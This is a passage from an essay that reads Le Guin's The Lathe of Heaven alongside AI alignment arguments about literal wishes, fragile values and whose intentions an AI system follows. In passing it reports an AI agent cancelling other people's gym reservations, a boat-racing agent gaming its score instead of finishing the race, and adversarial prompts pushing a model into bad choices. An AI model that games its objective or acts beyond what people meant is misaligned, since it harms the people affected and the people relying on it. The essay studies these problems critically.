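Current AI systems are also much better than the Outcome Pump at knowing what people mean. If someone asks a language model for a less crowded world, it can explain that the person does not want a plague. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay examining the case for expecting AI to end in catastrophe, points out that developers begin by training models on vast amounts of human writing. The models therefore need to grasp concepts such as helpfulness and honesty early on.

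*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) provides some experimental evidence for this. The study used a language model to recall moments from 824 works, mostly science fiction, in which a robot or AI made an important decision, and to write alternative decisions for each. People marked which decisions they found acceptable, producing a test set of 51 questions with 264 labelled answers. They approved of the choices made by the machines in the original stories only 21.2% of the time. A current model agreed with the human judgements 79.4% of the time, and 95.8% when its instructions included a "constitution", a list of written rules. One question put the model in the position of Bostrom's paperclip maker, able to turn human beings into paperclips. With the rules in place, it accepted options such as halting to consult its creators and rejected carrying on regardless.

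Schneier and Raghavan are much more pessimistic. They write that AI still cannot understand the unstated context that makes a request sensible, and they propose a "genie coefficient" to measure how far an agent's actions drift from what a person meant. The measure would be useful, but their claim about understanding seems too strong. The agent that cancelled other people's gym reservations could probably have explained, if asked, why those people would be annoyed.

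An AI can know what someone intends without being moved by it. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* concedes this, citing the phrase "the genie knows but doesn't care". The results from Sermanet and colleagues also illustrate the gap. When they used adversarial prompts to push the model into bad choices, its agreement with people fell from 79.4% to 23.3%, though it presumably knew as much about human preferences as before. The written rules raised the figure to 92.3%, which is encouraging, but the model only had to judge options in a dilemma that someone had already described, whereas an agent in the middle of a task would also have to notice the dilemma.

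Yudkowsky added a note to his essay in May 2024 to make the same distinction. People had been citing the essay as proof that he once expected superintelligent machines to have trouble understanding human values. He replied that it was about how complex those values are, which matters for what developers must get an AI to want, not for what it could predict or understand. He goes a little too far in insisting that the example is not about AI at all, since the essay sorts genies by intelligence as well as power. But the distinction is sound, and readers could have found it in the original essay, where he wrote that a safe genie must share the values that led you to make the wish, in which case you hardly need to make it.

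A commenter on Schneier and Raghavan's essay proposed a simpler approach, telling the AI not to do things no reasonable person would want. That might help a good deal if the system already tries to do what people mean, but otherwise the system would follow only the literal wording of this instruction too.

The novel contains a version of this gap within one person. When awake, Orr understands Haber's intentions and cares about other people, but neither his understanding nor his concern controls his dreams. After a dream goes wrong, he can explain clearly to Haber how it did. This suggests that we shouldn't judge an AI system by its answers alone, because a model that describes our wishes accurately in conversation may still not follow them when it carries out a task. However, Orr is horrified by what he has done, while Bostrom's machine would have no reason to be.

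### Whether a small error has to end in disaster

An AI that acts on the wrong goal might do only slight harm, but Yudkowsky has argued elsewhere that human value is "fragile", so that losing a single part of it could make the future worthless. Without our dislike of boredom, for example, we might replay one perfect experience for ever, much like the minute of drugged ecstasy that Bostrom describes.

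*An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, examines the reasoning behind this. Suppose a machine's goal is close to ours but not identical. Among familiar outcomes, those that score well by its standard also tend to score well by ours. A powerful optimiser searches far beyond familiar outcomes, where the two standards may no longer match. The outcome that scores highest for the machine may then be no better for us than one picked at random, and almost any random arrangement of matter would be worthless to us.

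Carlsmith thinks this is not an "airtight" argument that a goal has to be exactly right, because it needs a fuller account of when and why the two standards diverge. He also cites the researcher Katja Grace, who observes that Yudkowsky's examples involve quite specific changes, such as removing consciousness altogether. A goal can differ slightly from ours in many other ways.

Carlsmith then applies the argument to people. Some of his friends would accept a future of blissful experiences with no contact with reality, which on Yudkowsky's view would destroy nearly everything of value. If every small difference in values were fatal, most people would be as dangerous to one another as a paperclip maker once they had enough power. Carlsmith expects that a great many would do far better than that. He leaves open how fragile value is, but anyone who trusts other people whose values don't quite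 match their own has to explain why no AI could deserve some of the same trust.

Haber's careless instruction about a horse did no harm, and his hurried plea for "everybody" ended a war, but his word "uncrowded" led to six billion deaths. These mixed results fit Carlsmith's doubt better than they fit the view that any omission is fatal. They cannot settle the question for AI, because the argument for fragility concerns extreme optimisation, and Orr's dreams usually stop well short of that.

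## Whether better wishes would have saved Haber

Haber blames the dreamer rather than his wishes, so once he has cured Orr he connects himself to the Augmentor. In *A Peculiar State of Poise*, an essay on the novel's politics, Berlatsky (2020) quotes Haber's boast that there will be no more tension between Orr's "will to nihilism" and his own "will to progress".

Haber's dream is a nightmare that spreads. Buildings turn to jelly, the grey Heather vanishes, and at the centre is "the presence of absence", an emptiness into which everything falls. Orr has to cross the dissolving city and switch off the machine. Watson (1975), in *Le Guin's Lathe of Heaven and the Role of Dick*, notes that Orr gets there by willing the route and the OFF switch back into existence. Haber has lost his mind, and the surviving world is a jumble of several histories. People call the event "The Break".

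Haber nearly ended the world the first time he dreamed in Orr's place, which counts against his theory that Orr's resistance had been spoiling his plans. Orr's dreams had always left a world with streets, jobs and a past that made sense, and some of what Haber took for sabotage may have kept his wishes from doing worse.

But Haber still relied on a wish-granter. He had promised "conscious, careful planning for the good of all", then replaced Orr's sleeping mind with his own, which could not plan carefully either.

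The emptiness of the nightmare also seems to come from Haber himself. In chapter 5 he reflects that a person is "defined solely by the extent of his influence over other people". Shmoop's *The Lathe of Heaven Philosophical Viewpoints (Utilitarianism) Quotes* connects this belief with his collapse, since a man who holds it has nothing to define him when he is alone. If so, someone else might have dreamed better, and the disaster counts against Haber more than against ruling by dreams. The novel never shows a dreamer carrying out his considered wishes exactly. Orr objects to the whole project on other grounds.

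### The woman with snakebite

In chapter 6 Haber suggests that it is "man's very purpose on earth" to change things and make a better world. Orr replies that things don't have purposes, and asks, "What's the function of a galaxy?" He thinks it matters that we are part of the whole, like a thread in a cloth. He says it is wrong "to force the pattern of things" and asks Haber to remember how the last dream turned out. Haber tires of the discussion and connects him to the Augmentor.

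Haber has a better argument than the one about purposes. He asks Orr whether he would give antivenom to a woman with a snakebite if he had some. Orr hesitates. He says that the cure might keep her from a better life if reincarnation is a fact, or that she might go home and murder six people in her village.

Haber easily wins this exchange. The woman might equally go home and save six people, so such speculation gives no reason to withhold the antivenom, and without it she may die. Orr's answer, which Berlatsky calls a "weasily ethics-professor excuse", would rule out almost any kindness.

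Orr comes to agree, deciding later in the novel that both the comparison and his own arguments were false. He now thinks that you do have to help another person, but that "it's not right to play God with masses of people". Good motives and a belief that you are right are not enough, because you also have to be "in touch". Haber is not, Orr thinks, because he sees the world "only as a means to his end".

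The number of people affected can't be the whole difference. A city that cleans its water supply changes many people's lives without asking each of them, and few would call that playing God. Knowledge matters more, since a doctor knows what antivenom does, while Haber had no idea that "uncrowded" would lead to a plague. But if ignorance were the only problem, Haber could solve it with practice.

Consent is a harder problem to solve. People can find out what the city is doing to their water, complain about the taste and vote out the council, but the people whose world Haber changes cannot complain or vote him out. Shotwell (2024), in *All we have is means*, describes Orr as reflecting on how he and Haber are shaping the world "without its consent". Orr grants that Haber means well, but also objects on his own behalf to "his using me as an instrument".

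Haber could answer that nobody consented to the old world either. The children with kwashiorkor did not choose it, and a man who could change it and refused would also be deciding how they lived. This is a serious point, and Orr doesn't answer it by saying there is a pattern we shouldn't force. But while it is an argument for feeding the children, it doesn't make Haber the right person to decide, alone and in secret, what kind of world they should have.

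### Whose intention the dream should follow

Suppose Haber had found a dreamer who always did exactly what Haber meant. AI researchers often aim for something similar, and *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) explains why it would not be enough. Gabriel distinguishes several things that an AI system might follow when it acts for someone.

The simplest thing to align a system with is the person's instructions, but it may take them too literally. Researchers trained an agent to maximise its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, and it went round in circles collecting points without ever finishing the race. A system that followed the person's intentions would have tried to finish. Haber's perfect dreamer would likewise have understood that "uncrowded" did not mean a plague. Since perverse instantiation means violating the wisher's intentions, following them would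 prevent it completely, and the six billion people who died in the plague would have lived.

Gabriel goes further because intentions can be misinformed, irrational or harmful even when clearly expressed. Haber defends the killing of people with cancer as good for the community, so a dreamer who understood his intentions perfectly would have no reason to stop it.

An AI could instead learn a person's preferences from his behaviour. This would be alarming in Haber's case, because he promotes himself more consistently than he does anything else. The AI could also follow the preferences he would have if he were rational and well informed. But Gabriel, citing the philosopher David Hume, points out that such a person can still want to harm others. Haber knew as much about the plague as anyone alive, yet he drank to the world it produced.

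Gabriel also considers people's objective interests, but something can be in my interest without my having any right to it. He prefers that AI follow values, doing what it morally ought to do as an individual or a society defines it. Haber has such values. He wants less hunger, no war and no racism, and many people would agree with him, but they would disagree about what to sacrifice for these goals. Gabriel thinks that even someone who had discovered the true morality could not expect to persuade everyone by reason and evidence. Building a single moral doctrine into a powerful technology would therefore mean imposing it on people who reject it, which could lead to "forms of domination".

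Gabriel quotes Wiener's 1960 warning that we had better be sure a machine's purpose is the one "which we really desire". Wiener doesn't specify whose desires "we" refers to. In the novel, Haber's desires set the purpose, whether or not the dreams fulfil his wishes as he meant them.

Gabriel looks for fairer ways to choose. People with different beliefs might already agree on some principles, such as basic human rights, and these would rule out both the plague and the shooting of the sick, whatever Haber intended. People could also discuss the principles and then vote on them. Or we could ask what people would choose behind the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or their place in society. Anyone considering the plague behind the veil would face about a six in seven chance of dying in it. But someone who might belong to a persecuted race could reasonably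 accept the grey world, so a fair procedure might sometimes choose one of Haber's own wishes.

The procedure would have to come before the dream. Asking people afterwards whether they liked the new world would prove little, because the dream would have changed them too, and almost everyone would have adapted completely. Gabriel describes a milder form of this problem in ordinary life, where people with few opportunities may learn to want less than they deserve.

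### Haber's promotions

Nobody chooses Haber for this work, and each promotion makes him harder to stop. He begins as a little-known researcher, but by chapter 9 world leaders come to confer with him. LitCharts notes that the dream that reorganised the government also gave Orr, a draftsman in every earlier version of history, a prestigious job he hates at the Civil Planning Bureau.

Haber tells Orr that he often daydreams about being a hero who saves a girl, a besieged city or a whole planet, and that such dreams are a lot of fun so long as he keeps them "where they belong". Berlatsky traces how Haber's pursuit of the power to do good becomes inseparable from the pursuit of power. Haber, who finds it "almost irresistible" to dominate Orr, also becomes more aggressive towards him.

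In 2014 the writer Doug Hill compared Haber with Larry Page, then the chief executive of Google, on his blog The Question Concerning Technology. The chair of a conference about Wiener had told Hill that every engineer he had met believed their work would benefit humankind. This reminded Hill of an interview published the day before, in which Page acknowledged that people were uneasy about new technology but said he was excited about improving things for them and that his own worry was "the opposite". Hill listened to an audiobook of *The Lathe of Heaven* on the drive home and concluded that Page had "his hands on the levers of the dream machine".

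Hill writes that Haber must gain stature to achieve his goals, but this isn't obvious. Orr could have ended a war from the couch in the windowless office, since his dreams take effect without a government. A high position may protect Haber from people like Lelache who want to inspect his methods, but most of his promotions do nothing for humanity. Hill's claim fits Page better, since he needed a large company to carry out his plans.

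Haber and Page are most alike in their attitudes. Both expect to improve other people's lives, and neither regards those people's doubts as a reason to slow down. Their power is less alike, because people knew what Google was, could read criticism of it and could avoid at least some of its products, whereas nobody in the novel could refuse to turn grey. Hill also bases his view of Page on a few remarks in one interview. But his reading applies to technology that works exactly as its makers intend, which a reading based on perverse instantiation does not.

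### The Taoist reading

Hill complains that Page isn't much interested in "stillness", which is Orr's word. When Haber says that existence is essentially change, Orr replies that change is one aspect of it and stillness is the other. Readers often explain Orr's outlook by Taoism, the Chinese tradition to which Chuang Tzu belongs, and especially by its ideal of *wu wei*, or acting without forcing things. The novel opens with an image of this ideal, a jellyfish that drifts wherever the ocean carries it.

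The title also supports a Taoist reading, though partly by accident. Haber is the kind of person Chuang Tzu had in mind, who cannot stop where understanding stops. Le Guin later acknowledged, in an interview and in the notes to her own version of the *Tao Te Ching* (1997), that the lathe was a mistranslation. The Chinese phrase means something closer to "heavenly equilibrium". That suits the novel at least as well, because an equilibrium needs nobody to run it, and Haber's mistake is to think of the world as something he can operate, like a lathe.

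Orr tells Haber much the same thing. In a passage that Shotwell quotes, he says "We're in the world, not against it" and that trying to stand outside things and run them doesn't work. The website SciFi Mind quotes a similar thought about Lelache. She believes she is part of a whole, and a person who believes this "has no desire whatever, at any time, to play God".

This still leaves room for action. Just before Haber's own dream, Orr warns him that he must learn "the skill, the arts, the limits", and that a conscious mind has to be part of the whole "intentionally and carefully". He is asking Haber to dream with more care.

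This argument against Haber is still weaker than the argument from consent. The way things were going in Portland included war and starving children, and anyone comfortable enough could mistake that for the natural balance. Some critics think the novel makes this mistake.

### Whether the novel recommends doing nothing

Berlatsky accuses the novel of quietism, the view that we should accept the world as it is instead of trying to change it. He groups the book with anticommunist dystopias such as George Orwell's *1984*, in which plans for a perfect society produce a nightmare, and calls Orr "a kind of inaction hero". He contrasts Le Guin with Joanna Russ, another science fiction writer of the period. In Russ's *The Two of Them* (1978), a wise man begins to doubt the wisdom of remaking people's lives, and the heroine considers his words, then shoots him and frees her sister.

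A commenter on the essay replied that quietism is a common misreading of Taoism, and that Le Guin's target is control from above, not revolution. Berlatsky answered that people often connect Taoism with quietism and that he was more sceptical of her approach. He also acknowledges that Orr withdraws his argument about the snakebite, and that Haber's causes, peace and racial equality, belong mostly to the left.

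Watson, writing in 1975, finds strength in Orr's apparent passivity. He compares Orr to a body with inertia, which is hard to push off course, and gives Orr's dogged walk to the OFF switch as an example. Lelache similarly considers him the strongest person she has ever known, because nobody can move him "away from the center". Watson also distinguishes the balance Le Guin values elsewhere in her fiction from "static conservatism", because it requires people to keep remaking the world without overloading any part of it.

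Shotwell offers the fullest political defence. She reads Le Guin as an anarchist and builds on Orr's thought that there may never be an end to justify the means, so that "all we have is means". She concludes that a movement that wants a democratic society should make its own decisions democratically. She finds a model in the Aliens, some of whom also have Orr's gift. They tell him that it is too much for one person to handle alone, and they dream together. In the Boston Review essay *What Good Can Dreaming Do?*, Howard (2022) similarly treats dreams in the novel as an essential source of hope that can take an authoritarian form.

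This defence explains how someone can share Haber's hopes and still oppose him. Anarchists object to rulers, including well-meaning ones, and the anarchist magazine Fifth Estate (2010) praised the novel's vision of "the perils of misguided ambitions". But Shotwell has to take her alternative from the Aliens, because the human characters never decide together what sort of world they want. And a group that dreamed together would still be changing the lives of everyone outside it.

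The best evidence against quietism is that Orr restored a destroyed world before the novel begins. He tells Lelache in the cabin that a nuclear war destroyed it in April 1998, and that he dreamed it back as he lay dying in the ruins. His dream produced the hungry, crowded world of the first chapter, which was still far better than no world at all. This is the largest intervention in the book, and nobody agreed to it. Even Berlatsky accepts that playing God was right in this case.

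The dream doesn't quite make Orr a man of action, since he did not plan it and has been afraid of his power ever since. His walk through Haber's nightmare is better evidence that he is one, because he is awake and chooses to go.

The 1998 dream also makes it hard to argue that nobody should ever remake the world without consent. By that rule Orr wronged the billions of people he brought back, though very few of them would have objected. He could not have asked them first, whereas Haber could have asked the people of Portland, who had views about their own lives. Haber might answer that famine was an emergency too, and for the sick children it certainly was. But Orr went back to being a draftsman after he saved the world, while Haber kept finding reasons for another session.
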